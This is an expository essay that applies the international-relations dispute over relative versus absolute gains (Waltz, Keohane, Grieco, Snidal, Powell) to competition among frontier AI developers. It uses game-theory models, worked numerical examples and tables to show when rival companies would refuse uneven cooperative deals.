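# Relative and absolute gains among competing AI developers

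## The relative-gains dispute and the question about AI companies

In the study of international relations, an absolute gain is what a state gets from an agreement or action, regardless of what other states get. A relative gain is what it gets compared with them. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars disagreed about which kind of gain governments consider when deciding whether to cooperate. The answer mattered because a state that objects to its partner gaining more may reject agreements that would leave it better off. The same question applies to the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete closely and could benefit from some agreements with one another, but they would seldom benefit equally.

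Suppose companies A and B could share a data centre that neither would fill alone, and that sharing would raise A's profit by $100 million and B's by $300 million. If A cares about its absolute gain, it will agree. If it cares about its relative gain, it may well refuse, because B would gain $200 million more than A. But A might also refuse because it expects B to spend the extra money on winning over A's customers, which could eventually cost A more than $100 million. Or A's leaders might want to beat B even if that means giving up profit. Anyone trying to broker the deal would need to know which of these two motives was behind a refusal, because a safeguard against the later loss would address only the first.

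The companies in question are the frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable in the world. In late 2026 OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) lead the field. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, compete with them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind. Investors, customers and the press rank these companies by market share, scores on public tests (benchmarks) and success in hiring sought-after researchers. Market share affects profit directly, while a top benchmark score affects it only if buyers, investors or recruits act on it. In a Financial Times commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blamed the deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. That may be right, but two companies with no feud could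 also race if they wanted the same customers.

### The dispute over states

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of an authority above the actors that can enforce agreements, rather than chaos. No world government protects a state from its neighbours, so each state must look after itself. Waltz argued that when such a state considers a deal that would benefit both sides, it has to ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that takes two thirds of the benefit may use its larger share to damage or destroy the other. Waltz's states watch a partner's gains because they want to survive, not out of envy, and those gains could turn into military strength.

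In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted much of this picture but denied that it led to such gloomy conclusions. He adopted the realists' model of the state as a rational egoist, an actor that ranks outcomes consistently and judges them only by its own welfare. Critics had accused earlier believers in international institutions of quietly relying on idealistic assumptions, and Keohane wanted an argument that would work for selfish states.

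The obstacle for such states is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated than if they both defected. In the usual story, a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. If neither confesses, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Keohane also gave the game in points, where more is better, with the row player's score first in each cell.

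| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for Row whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

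Repetition can change the result. Suppose the players meet repeatedly with no known last round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who cheats gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). A player gains nothing overall by cheating if a point in the next round is worth at least half a point today. If the last round is known, both players defect in it, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

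Keohane argued that states could also build institutions that make this kind of cooperation easier. He called them regimes, meaning shared principles, norms, rules and procedures for one area of policy, such as trade. A regime gives governments information about one another, makes agreements easier to negotiate and gives them more to lose by breaking agreements. For example, a state that violates a trade regime by discriminating against a partner's exports may damage its dealings on many other matters. Keohane conceded to the realists that the strongest members largely shape a regime and that governments often bend or break its rules. He also accepted that, because states are sovereign, a regime cannot have the firm legal basis that rules have inside a country.

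Grieco (1988) gave the realist reply in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, arguing that Keohane and like-minded scholars had misunderstood anarchy. They took its main consequence to be that nobody can stop a partner from cheating. Realists add that nobody can stop a partner from using force, which gives a state reason to worry even about an agreement that everyone keeps. Inspectors can expose cheating, but they can't protect a state from a partner that keeps every promise and grows stronger by doing so. Four years later, Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, thought Grieco's article must be among the most cited recent articles in the field.

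Grieco did not deny that states want absolute gains, or that cheating is a real danger. He also allowed a state's worry about its partner's share to vary from one partner to another, and included that worry in a formula for what a state gets out of an agreement. He objected to the assumption that actors are interested only in their own returns. Arthur Stein, another theorist of regimes, had acknowledged that this was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest", and Grieco doubted that anyone could hold this view and still claim to start from realist premises. Much of the quarrel is about what "egoist" means. Keohane's egoist is indifferent to what others get, while Grieco's state is just as selfish but has to care what others get because it affects its own safety.

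### The firm in both theories

Waltz and Keohane both took their reasoning from economics, where the actors are firms, so asking about AI companies applies that reasoning to firms again.

Waltz modelled the international system on a market. Each firm pursues its own ends, but together their actions create a pressure that no firm intended or can escape. Because this pressure rewards some conduct and punishes the rest, economists can predict much about how firms behave from the structure of the market, especially the number of large firms. Waltz applied this reasoning to states, replacing profit with survival as the assumed goal.

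Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this way of thinking to evolutionary economics, which explains how firms behave by which ones stay in business. Rendall objects that states can survive under many different policies. The objection also applies to companies. If a market quickly bankrupts any company that gives up profit, only profit-seekers will be left, whatever their founders wanted. But a company with patient investors can give up profit for years and stay in business, so its survival is poor evidence about its motives.

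Keohane drew on the economics of market failure, which studies why people who could gain by trading sometimes do not trade. For example, a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will not pay a good car's price, and the owner of a good car will not sell for less. A dealer with a reputation to protect makes the sale possible. Keohane thought regimes can do something similar for governments.

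He also examined the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people could bargain their way out of such failures without the state's help. In one example, soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes that a laundry hangs out to dry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it an amount in between to stop, and both are better off. Keohane pointed out that Coase's result depends on clear legal liability, full information and costless bargaining, none of which exists among states. With more than two parties, bargaining may fail even when it is costless, because for every coalition there may be another that some member would prefer. This matters for AI because the industry has more than two leading developers.

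The soot example also shows what Grieco thought was missing. Suppose the laundry pays the factory $19,000, so that the laundry saves $1,000 and the factory clears $9,000. The laundry's owner has no reason to mind the factory's larger gain, since a paint factory can't use the money to hurt a laundry. If the soot came from a competing laundry across the street, the owner would have to think about what the competitor might do with the money.

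The owner in both versions is a textbook profit-seeking company. It chooses whatever brings it the most profit over the long run, counting later profits somewhat less than present ones, and gives weight to a rival's profit only where it affects its own. Textbook firms behave very differently in a crowded market than in a monopoly, but they have the same aim in both. The political scientist Steven Miller, drawing on Robert Powell's work, makes this point against the whole dispute in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. He complains that realists and liberals gave states different preferences, where an economist would have kept the preferences fixed and looked at how the situation changed behaviour.

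Waltz and Keohane both cited William Fellner's 1949 study of oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers. Fellner described what he called quasi-agreements, understandings that no court would enforce but that still stabilize sellers' expectations of one another. Keohane compared regimes to these quasi-agreements. Waltz drew a more pessimistic lesson from Fellner, that firms could earn the most jointly if they pooled everything and gave up all means of competing, but no firm can foresee how strong its partners will be in ten years, so each holds back part of its strength in order to survive. This comes close to attributing a concern for relative position to ordinary firms, without assuming that they enjoy beating anyone.

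Companies are safer than Waltz's states in that courts enforce their contracts and the police protect their buildings. The worst that normally happens to a failing company is bankruptcy, after which its staff find other jobs. But the law gives much less help with agreements among competitors to hold back. Courts will not enforce a cartel, and competition authorities may prosecute one. For these agreements, companies are in something like anarchy, except that an authority above them may forbid the agreement.

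The oil industry shows that companies can cooperate under such conditions, at least for a time. Keohane recounts that before 1939 a small number of international firms dominated the trade and followed explicit rules on where they could produce oil and where and how they could sell it. The best known of these rules were set by the Red Line and "As-Is" agreements of 1928. After the Second World War the companies still avoided undercutting one another, though more as a matter of practice than under formal rules. This restraint broke down as the governments of oil-producing countries became more assertive and independent companies entered the international market. It had made the companies money at their customers' expense, so it isn't evidence of goodwill between them, but it does show that rivals can keep to an arrangement for decades when they profit from it.

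### Three reasons to mind a rival's success

An AI company may act against a rival for reasons that look alike from outside.

A company can compete without caring how it ranks against its rivals. It loses a sale when a customer chooses a rival's model, so it cuts its prices, improves its product and guards its methods. These steps lower the rival's profit, but the company takes them to win customers. It will also turn down deals that would lose it money. If B offers A $100 million for the use of a technique, and A would lose $150 million in sales once B had it, A would be $50 million worse off and has reason to refuse regardless of what B gains.

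Induced concern for rank means caring about position only because it affects one's own later gains. In the data-centre case, suppose B would use its larger saving to build a better model, which would take $150 million of profit from A over the following years. Signing would then cost A a net $50 million, so a pure profit-seeker would refuse. Powell showed in 1991 how actors that want only absolute gains can come to behave this way. The concern can be strong where a lead might become permanent. Miller notes that a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other, and a company that has gone out of business cannot carry out the threat of later punishment that sustains cooperation in the repeated game.

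A taste for rank is a desire to be ahead of rivals for its own sake, even when this reduces long-run profit. A company with this taste might refuse to share the data centre even though B's saving would never cause it to lose a customer. It would give up $100 million to stop B from gaining $300 million.

In principle, an observer could distinguish a desire for rank itself from the other motives by checking whether the company refuses a deal that would raise its own long-run profit, and whether it spends money to lower a rival's profit without recovering that money.

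| Motive | A deal that raises its own long-run profit and raises the rival's more | Paying to lower a rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Signs | Does not pay for this; the rival's loss is a side effect of winning customers |
| Induced concern for rank | Signs, once it has counted what the rival's lead will cost it | Pays only if it expects to earn the money back later |
| Taste for rank | May refuse | May pay with no prospect of earning it back |

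The tests are hard to apply because long-run profit is a forecast. A company that sells below cost to hurt a competitor can say that it expects to recover the loss, and it may sincerely believe so. If it never recovers the loss, it may have wanted to rank above its competitor, or it may only have forecast badly. The company's expectations when it made the decision matter more than the outcome, but outsiders seldom see them.

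A may also refuse for reasons unrelated to rank. It may turn down $100 million because it thinks it can hold out for $200 million of the $400 million on offer. Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, observes that when two sides divide something of fixed size, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. We should therefore expect haggling even from actors who care only about their own shares. A may also fear that B will break the agreement, which is the problem Keohane emphasized, rather than Grieco's concern about relative gains. Keohane warned against inferring a conflict of interests from a failure to cooperate, and gave the example of Romeo and Juliet, who wanted the same thing but died because a message did not arrive.

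Comparing refusals across situations in which a rival's gain is more or less dangerous is more informative. Suppose B sold only in a country where A could not operate, and had no prospect of moving into A's markets. If A now agreed to share the data centre on the same terms, its earlier refusal was probably about later profit. If A still refused, with no better offer in prospect and no reason to fear cheating, it more likely cared about rank itself. This also partly answers Miller, who regards the dispute over states as a clash of assumptions that evidence cannot settle. That seems right when the only evidence is a list of refusals, since either assumption can be made to fit them. It is less convincing when the danger from a rival's gain varies and the terms of the deal stay the same, because the two assumptions then predict different decisions.

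## How caring about a rival's share changes which deals are acceptable

Grieco's formula makes it possible to work out how much a state must mind its partner's gain before it rejects a particular deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains from an agreement, W is what its partner gains, and U is the state's utility, or how much it values the agreement given both gains. The sensitivity coefficient, k, measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. If k is 0, the state cares only about V, like Keohane's egoist. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain.

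The same arithmetic applies to companies. Suppose a deal would bring company A $10 million and company B $14 million, and neither gets anything without it. The gap is $4 million, so A values the deal at 10 − 4k million dollars. If k is 1, the deal is worth $6 million to A, and A signs. If k is 2.5, the deal is worth nothing to A, and above 2.5 A refuses, giving up $10 million to stop B from getting $14 million. B would sign whatever its own k is, because the gap is in its favour.

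In general, A refuses once k exceeds its own gain divided by the gap, V/(W − V).

| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | A refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal just described | 10 | 14 | 2.5 |
| A split of two to one, as in Waltz's example | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| The shared data centre | 100 | 300 | 0.5 |

The value of k at which A refuses depends only on the proportions of the split, so it would be the same if both companies stood to gain ten times as much.

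Economists usually express this concern as a rival weight, w. The company maximizes its own profit plus w times its rival's profit, so a negative w means that it wants the rival to earn less. Multiplying out Grieco's formula gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k doesn't change how the company ranks deals, and gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W, so w = −k/(1 + k).

| k | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 9 | Very large |
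|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.71 | −0.9 | Close to −1 |

With a weight w of −0.5, a company would pay $1 million to cost its rival more than $2 million. As k grows, w approaches −1 but never goes below it. So no company that fits Grieco's formula would pay $1 million to cost its rival less than $1 million, however much it cares about relative position.

### Fear of falling behind

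Grieco meant k to express fear. He compared it to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which stands for one state's fear of another. According to Lieshout, Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies. He called states "defensive positionalists" if they watch their position out of fear that others might overtake them.

Other scholars had read realism differently. Oran Young thought that realists saw states as "status maximizers", each trying to reach the highest rank it could. Joanne Gowa suggested that a state might show "negative altruism" and try to widen the gap between its payoff and another state's. In the notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco allowed that some states may be like this, but insisted that all states fear being overtaken.

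The formula does not quite match that description. If A gets 14 and B gets 10, A values the deal at 14 + 4k, which is more than the money it receives. A company with these preferences values being ahead, and would pay to damage a rival that was already far behind. Applying k only when W is larger than V would describe a purely defensive company. The two versions give the same value to any deal in which B gains more, so A's refusal of such a deal can't show which version fits A. If A spent money to widen a lead it already had, without expecting to profit from the wider lead, that would be better evidence for the original formula.

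We also can't infer the source of the concern from the size of k, because a k of 3 could reflect either an induced concern for rank or a taste for it.

Lieshout argued that the formula misrepresents realism because it contradicts Grieco's own verbal rule, that a state will decline an arrangement, even one that brings it large gains, if it believes its partners are gaining more. In Lieshout's example, a deal is worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, and k is 0.7. The formula gives the first state 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it signs, although under the verbal rule it should refuse. But only a state with an unlimited k would give up any gain, however large, to avoid falling slightly behind. The verbal rule therefore looks like the mistake, and the formula, which lets a state accept a worse relative position in return for a large enough gain, is more believable.

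Lieshout's other objection is more serious. A state has to compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses, and Grieco left this out. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Similarly, suppose that without the deal A would lose $5 million while B lost nothing. Refusing would then be worth −5 − 5k to A, because A would lose $5 million and also fall $5 million behind B. Signing is still worth 10 − 4k, which is higher at every value of k. The threshold of 2.5 applies only if refusing leaves both companies where they were.

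### Evening out the gains

If A's k is above 2.5, B can still make the deal acceptable to A with a side payment, a transfer between the partners that is separate from the deal's own benefits. If B pays A $2 million, each ends up with $12 million. Because there is no longer a gap, A values the deal at 12 whatever its k. B gives up $2 million of its gain to keep the remaining $12 million.

A smaller payment is often enough, because each $1 million B pays A narrows the gap by $2 million. With k at 5, A values the original deal at −10. A payment of $1 million leaves A with $11 million and B with $13 million, which A values at 11 − 5 × 2 = 1, so it accepts the deal.

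Governments do make such payments. Grieco noted that Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to attract them to the European Monetary System, which linked European currencies. When the Nordic countries negotiated over an economic union called Nordek in 1968–70, Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. These cases show that money can hold an agreement together, but not that concern about relative gains was the obstacle. A government that expected to lose from an agreement would also want compensation, and so might one that saw a chance to bargain for more.

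Companies can even out their gains by paying one another in cash, shares or discounts, but A has to know what B stands to gain. If B stands to gain $14 million but convinces A that the figure is $11 million, a payment of half a million will appear to make the gains equal. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, gave this as a reason that institutions matter more when gains are uneven. Their example was an alliance that discloses its members' military spending and capacities so that each member can check the others'. An auditor with access to both companies' books could similarly check what each one gains.

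Keohane and Martin also pointed out that partners can usually cooperate in more than one way, and each way suits some of them better than others, so they may all want an agreement and still fail to settle on one. An institution can help by making one option stand out.

Cash does little to address A's concern if B gains something other than money. If the deal gave B a technical lead, A might take the $2 million and still be just as worried about the lead.

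### From trust to the prisoner's dilemma

Caring about rank can also prevent cooperation that would otherwise require only trust. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to adopt a common technical standard. If both adopt it, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2.

Each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to adopt the standard, adopting gives it 4 and holding out gives it 3. If it expects the other to hold out, adopting gives it 1 and holding out gives it 2. Both companies adopting and both holding out are therefore Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each company will adopt the standard if it is sure the other will.

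Now apply Grieco's formula. When both cooperate or both defect there is no gap, so the values stay at 4 and 2. A company that defects alone gets 3 and is 2 ahead, which it values at 3 + 2k. The company it leaves behind values its position at 1 − 2k. Defecting against a cooperative partner becomes tempting once 3 + 2k is more than 4, which happens when k exceeds 0.5. With k at 1, the game looks like this, with the row player's value first:

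| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, although nothing about the standard or the money has changed.

Keohane's remedy of repeated play still works, but it requires more patience. A company that cheats gains 2k − 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. With k at 1, cheating leaves it no better off as long as a point in the next round is worth at least a third of a point today. With k at 5, the next round's point must be worth at least about 0.82 of a point today. The threat of mutual defection would never deter a company that cared only about the gap, because mutual defection leaves it level with its rival, just as mutual cooperation does.

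Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors and give a good reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that they matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* (Ebina 海老名, 2022), a study of relative gains and repeated negotiations, restates the model as own payoff minus r times the partner's payoff. Across several standard games, including the assurance game, a prisoner's dilemma results only when r is high. Here r is the rival weight with its sign reversed, so in the example it has to exceed one third. Ebina uses r for both the threat that a partner's gain poses to a state's security and envy of that gain. The mathematics is the same for both, so the model doesn't help to tell the two motives apart.

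Ebina then simulated two governments that negotiate repeatedly over a policy that neither likes. Each chooses a negotiator, and the result of one round becomes the starting point for the next. In the model, talks start at 3 for each side and the best even compromise is at 0.5. Governments that cared only about absolute gains reached 1.16 in the first round and were almost at the compromise by the tenth. With r at 0.9, equivalent to a k of 9, governments chose tougher negotiators and moved only to 2.51 in the first round. They reached 1.07 after ten rounds and 0.54 after fifty, while governments with r at 1 never moved from 3.

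Ebina found this mildly encouraging, because anything short of total rivalry eventually led to agreement. He also warned that governments that care about rank gain little from each new round, so they may stop negotiating. That warning seems more important for companies whose products go out of date within a year or two, since they may not have time for fifty rounds.

### The evidence from trade codes

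Grieco wanted to test realism where it seemed least likely to hold. Keohane had expected concern about relative gains to obstruct cooperation only when states pursue something like status, and Charles Lipson had expected this only in security matters. Neither would have expected it to obstruct trade between rich allies. If governments worried about relative gains even there, they would presumably worry about them elsewhere too.

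The test appeared in Grieco's book *Cooperation among Nations* (1990, reissued in 2018). Grieco studied the codes on non-tariff barriers that came out of the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations in the 1970s. Non-tariff barriers are obstacles to imports other than customs duties, and the codes covered matters such as import licensing and technical standards. Grieco examined how well the United States and the European Community complied with the codes between 1980 and 1987, and how they settled disputes and developed further rules. He compared this record with each theory's predictions and concluded that realism explained it better.

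Grieco had pointed to other cases before the book came out. Studies of Europe's attempt at monetary union in the 1970s suggested that it failed partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then accepted it as it grew less worried about how its share of the gains would compare with Sweden's. The Norwegian case is more informative because Norway's worry changed while its partner stayed the same. Even so, a government that fears its industries will lose out to Sweden's may be worried about its own losses rather than Sweden's gains.

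The trade codes support the claim that governments object to uneven agreements, and that support is stronger because the codes were a hard case. They are weaker evidence of why governments object. The study covers one pair of partners over seven years, and researchers can observe k only through the refusals it is meant to explain.

Domestic politics is another difficulty. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, reviewed Grieco's book and one by Peter Haas, and criticized recent work on cooperation for neglecting politics within states. A European government might resist a code because it would hurt a protected industry at home, whatever the Americans gained. Similarly, a company's sales department might block a partnership that would benefit the whole business.

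### More than two companies

Snidal's best-known result is that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation less as the number of actors grows. To see why, suppose two companies make a deal that brings each of them 12 and the rest of the industry nothing. Each company's score is its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals, which is equivalent to a rival weight of −1 spread evenly over them.

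If the two are alone in the industry, each scores 12 − 12 = 0. With a third company outside the deal, each partner's rivals gain 6 on average, so each partner scores 12 − 6 = 6. If the industry has five companies and only these two sign, the rivals' average falls to 3 and each partner scores 9. If every company signs and gains 12, they all score 0.

| Companies in the industry | Score if two sign | Score if all sign |
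|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

Bystanders can make an uneven deal attractive. In the deal worth 10 to A and 14 to B, A scores −4 if they are the only two companies. If there is one other company outside the deal, B's gain counts half as much, and A scores 10 − 7 = 3. A now signs without a side payment, because it gains 10 relative to the bystander and loses only 4 relative to B.

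This gives rank-seekers a reason to form clubs and keep them small. In an industry of five, a member's score falls from 9 in a club of two to 6 in a club of three, 3 in a club of four and 0 when everyone has joined. Existing members would therefore rather keep others out. A company left outside a club of four scores −12 and would want to join, but admitting it would lower each member's score by 3 points.

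An even agreement across the whole industry improves nobody's rank, so a company that cares only about rank has no reason to work for it or oppose it. Few companies are likely to be so extreme. One with a rival weight of −0.5 would value the industry-wide deal at 6 and the two-company club at 10.5, so it would sign either but prefer the club. It would prefer the industry-wide deal only if that deal brought each company more than 21, whereas a company that cares only about its own profit would prefer it at anything over 12.

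### Grieco's objections and Snidal's reply

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is an exchange among the three scholars. Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He was less critical of Powell's model, but thought it left out other sources of concern about relative gains. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

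The five-company example shows how much can depend on such assumptions. It divides the gain evenly between the partners, so the gap that worried Grieco doesn't arise. It also has each company compare itself with the average rival. If A cared only about staying level with its most successful rival, a deal that gave A and B 12 each would score 0, however many other companies were in the industry. Snidal's additional proof makes it harder to dismiss his result as a product of one convenient model, but no proof can establish whether a real government or company worries about all its rivals or only one.

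A decade later, *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) challenged two other assumptions. Mosher argued that states compare gains in percentages, and that the number of states now grows because existing states break up, as the Soviet Union did. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can keep obstructing cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises.

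Whether a deal looks even can depend on whether gains are measured in dollars or percentages. If A is worth $50 million and B is worth $70 million, gains of $10 million and $14 million amount to 20% for each, so A has no reason to object. If B then paid A $2 million, A would grow by 24% and B by about 17%. State breakups have a rough counterpart among AI companies, as former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But a company that loses staff keeps its customers and computers, while a state that breaks up loses territory.

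Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states dominate, and an industry with a few leading companies resembles that case. Keohane and Martin overstated his finding when they said he had shown that relative gains are unlikely to matter much in any context with more than two states.

### How many rivals an AI company has

The number of companies at the AI frontier depends on which ones are counted. Milner raised the same problem about states, where it was unclear whether to count every potential partner, only those that negotiate, or only those that finally agree.

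If we count only the three leaders (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), a deal worth 12 to each of two of them gives both a score of 6. The score rises to 9 with five companies, when Meta and SpaceX are added, and to 10 with seven, when DeepSeek and Alibaba are added. Most of the change comes from adding a third company to the first two, and each further rival adds less.

Treating all seven as equals would exaggerate the number of serious rivals. Economists often allow for differences in size by squaring each company's market share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. By this measure, five equal companies count as five, but five with shares of 40%, 40%, 10%, 5% and 5% count as only about three.

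The same shares also affect which partners a company that cares about its rank would choose. Suppose one of the two large companies weights its rivals by their share of all its rivals' sales. The other large company has two thirds of those sales, so a deal that brings each of them 12 would score 4 (12 minus two thirds of 12). The same deal with one of the smallest companies would score 11. A leader that cares about its rank should therefore be more willing to cooperate with weak companies than with its closest competitor.

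Revenue and capability can give different counts of the leading developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models, so their sales understate the pressure they put on others. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a gain that would transform a smaller developer might hardly change Google's total revenue. On capability, three seems the best count for late 2026, with several weaker companies close enough to matter. That is enough to weaken the two-player problem considerably if each leader worries about the others roughly equally. But if OpenAI and Anthropic worry mainly about each other, as Murgia's account of their split suggests, deals between them still face the problem Grieco described, however many other companies there are.

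## When a lead over rivals becomes later profit

Grieco's formula can show that a company with a k of 3 will refuse the deal worth 10 to it and 14 to its rival, but it doesn't explain why the company's k is 3. Powell (1991) offered an explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in Powell's model want only absolute gains, yet they turn down uneven deals when a partner could later use its larger share against them.

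### Powell's model

Two states deal with each other over two periods. In the first, they choose their trade policies, and both become richer if they cooperate. In the second, they can trade again, or either can attack. Each wants to gain as much as possible over the two periods and is indifferent to what the other gets. But a state that gained more than the other in the first period is more likely to win a war in the second, and fighting is costly.

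If war is not an option, the threat of losing access to the other's market in the second period can keep both states to the agreement, even when one gains more than the other. This is largely what Keohane would expect.

Suppose A and B can use force against each other, and an agreement brings A 10 and B 14 in the first period. In the second period, each will receive 100 if they stay at peace. If they fight, the winner takes all 200, but both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Without the agreement, each would have an even chance of winning, so neither would gain by attacking. The agreement raises B's chance to 55%.

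If each side loses 5 by fighting, B can expect 0.55 × 200 − 5 = 105 from attacking, which is more than the 100 it gets in peacetime, so it attacks. A can then expect 0.45 × 200 − 5 = 85, which is 15 less than in peacetime. That loss is larger than the 10 A gained from the agreement, so A does better by refusing it at the start. If each side loses 15 by fighting, B can expect only 95 from attacking, so it stays at peace. A then keeps its gain of 10, so it signs the agreement.

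| Cost of fighting to each side | B expects from attacking | B's choice | What signing is worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | Attacks | −5 |
| 9 | 101 | Attacks | −9 |
| 15 | 95 | Stays at peace | 10 |

Greater losses from fighting make the agreement worse for A until they are large enough to deter B. When these losses are small, even agreements that benefit both sides equally can be undermined, because a state that cheats in the first period gains a lead and may prefer attacking to waiting for its partner to retaliate over trade.

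A has the same preferences in every row of the table. Powell therefore concluded that concern for relative gains comes from the constraints states face, and that many of the differences between Waltz's theory and Keohane's are special cases of one model. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Powell argued in a 1994 review that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state minds a partner's gain needs to be explained, for instance by whether attacking is easier than defending.

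In the example where fighting costs 5, A might try to buy peace. B would accept anything above 5 in the second period, and A would still profit if it paid less than 10. But the payment may make B stronger, and B could then demand more. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), Fearon studied two states that repeatedly bargain over territory, where the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war. They avoid war as long as those chances change smoothly with territory. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in relative power lead to wasteful outcomes even when both sides know all the relevant facts. An uneven deal is therefore more dangerous if it shifts the balance of power suddenly than if it does so gradually.

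Grieco objected in 1993 that the possible use of force is only one reason to worry about a partner's gains. A richer partner could, for example, drive a harder bargain in the next negotiation without threatening anyone. In the same exchange with Grieco and colleagues, Powell replied by discussing what different assumptions about preferences and constraints are useful for. Grieco's point limits what a model of war can explain, but the broader approach still works if the other worries are also about later losses. A modeller can add weaker bargaining power as another constraint, and would need to assume different preferences only for a state that valued rank for its own sake.

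### Deriving k for a company that wants only profit

The same reasoning produces Grieco's formula for a company with no taste for rank. Suppose each dollar by which B's gain exceeds A's will reduce A's later profit by s dollars. A values a dollar of later profit at d dollars today, where d is less than 1. A deal that brings A a gain of V and B a gain of W is then worth

V − ds(W − V)

to A. This is Grieco's formula with k = ds.

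Suppose d is 0.9 for the deal worth $10 million to A and $14 million to B. If s is 0.5, k is 0.45 and the deal's net value to A is 10 − 0.45 × 4 = $8.2 million, so A accepts. If s is 4, k is 3.6 and the net value is 10 − 3.6 × 4 = −$4.4 million, so A refuses. A seeks only profit in both cases, and it refuses the deal once s exceeds about 2.8.

An s of 4 looks high for a single year, since B would have to turn each extra dollar into a four-dollar loss for A. But the damage may last more than one year. Suppose each dollar of the gap costs A 50 cents in the first year after the deal (s = 0.5), and each later year's loss is a fixed multiple, r, of the previous year's. The discounted losses then add up to k = ds/(1 − dr), as long as dr is less than 1.

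| What happens to the yearly loss | r | k | Value of the deal to A ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears after one year | 0 | 0.45 | 8.2 |
| Halves each year | 0.5 | 0.82 | 6.7 |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | 0.9 | 2.37 | 0.5 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 4.5 | −8 |
| Grows by 10% a year | 1.1 | 45 | −170 |

A lead that fades has little effect on which deals A accepts, but one that lasts or compounds can make A refuse almost any deal that helps B more than A, even if A cares only about profit. Two companies with the same motives could therefore behave very differently if they disagreed about how long a lead lasts.

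Patience helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes cooperation harder, because a more patient company has a higher d and so minds a rival's lead more. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found a similar tension in a model where states bargain over terms and then have to keep to them. States that expect to live with an agreement for a long time have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms.

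Grieco's formula assumes that only the gap between A's and B's gains matters. But B's gain might hurt A regardless of what A gains, for instance if B spends it all on winning A's customers. If each dollar B gains costs A $1.50 in present value, paying $1 million to deprive B of $700,000 would be a sound investment for A rather than spite, because it would avoid a loss of $1.05 million. Grieco's formula rules out such a payment at any k.

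### When states minded a partner's gains

If concern for relative gains comes from later losses, it should be strong where an advantage carries over into later rounds of competition and weak where it doesn't. John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that states behave this way. In the terms used here, k depends on r.

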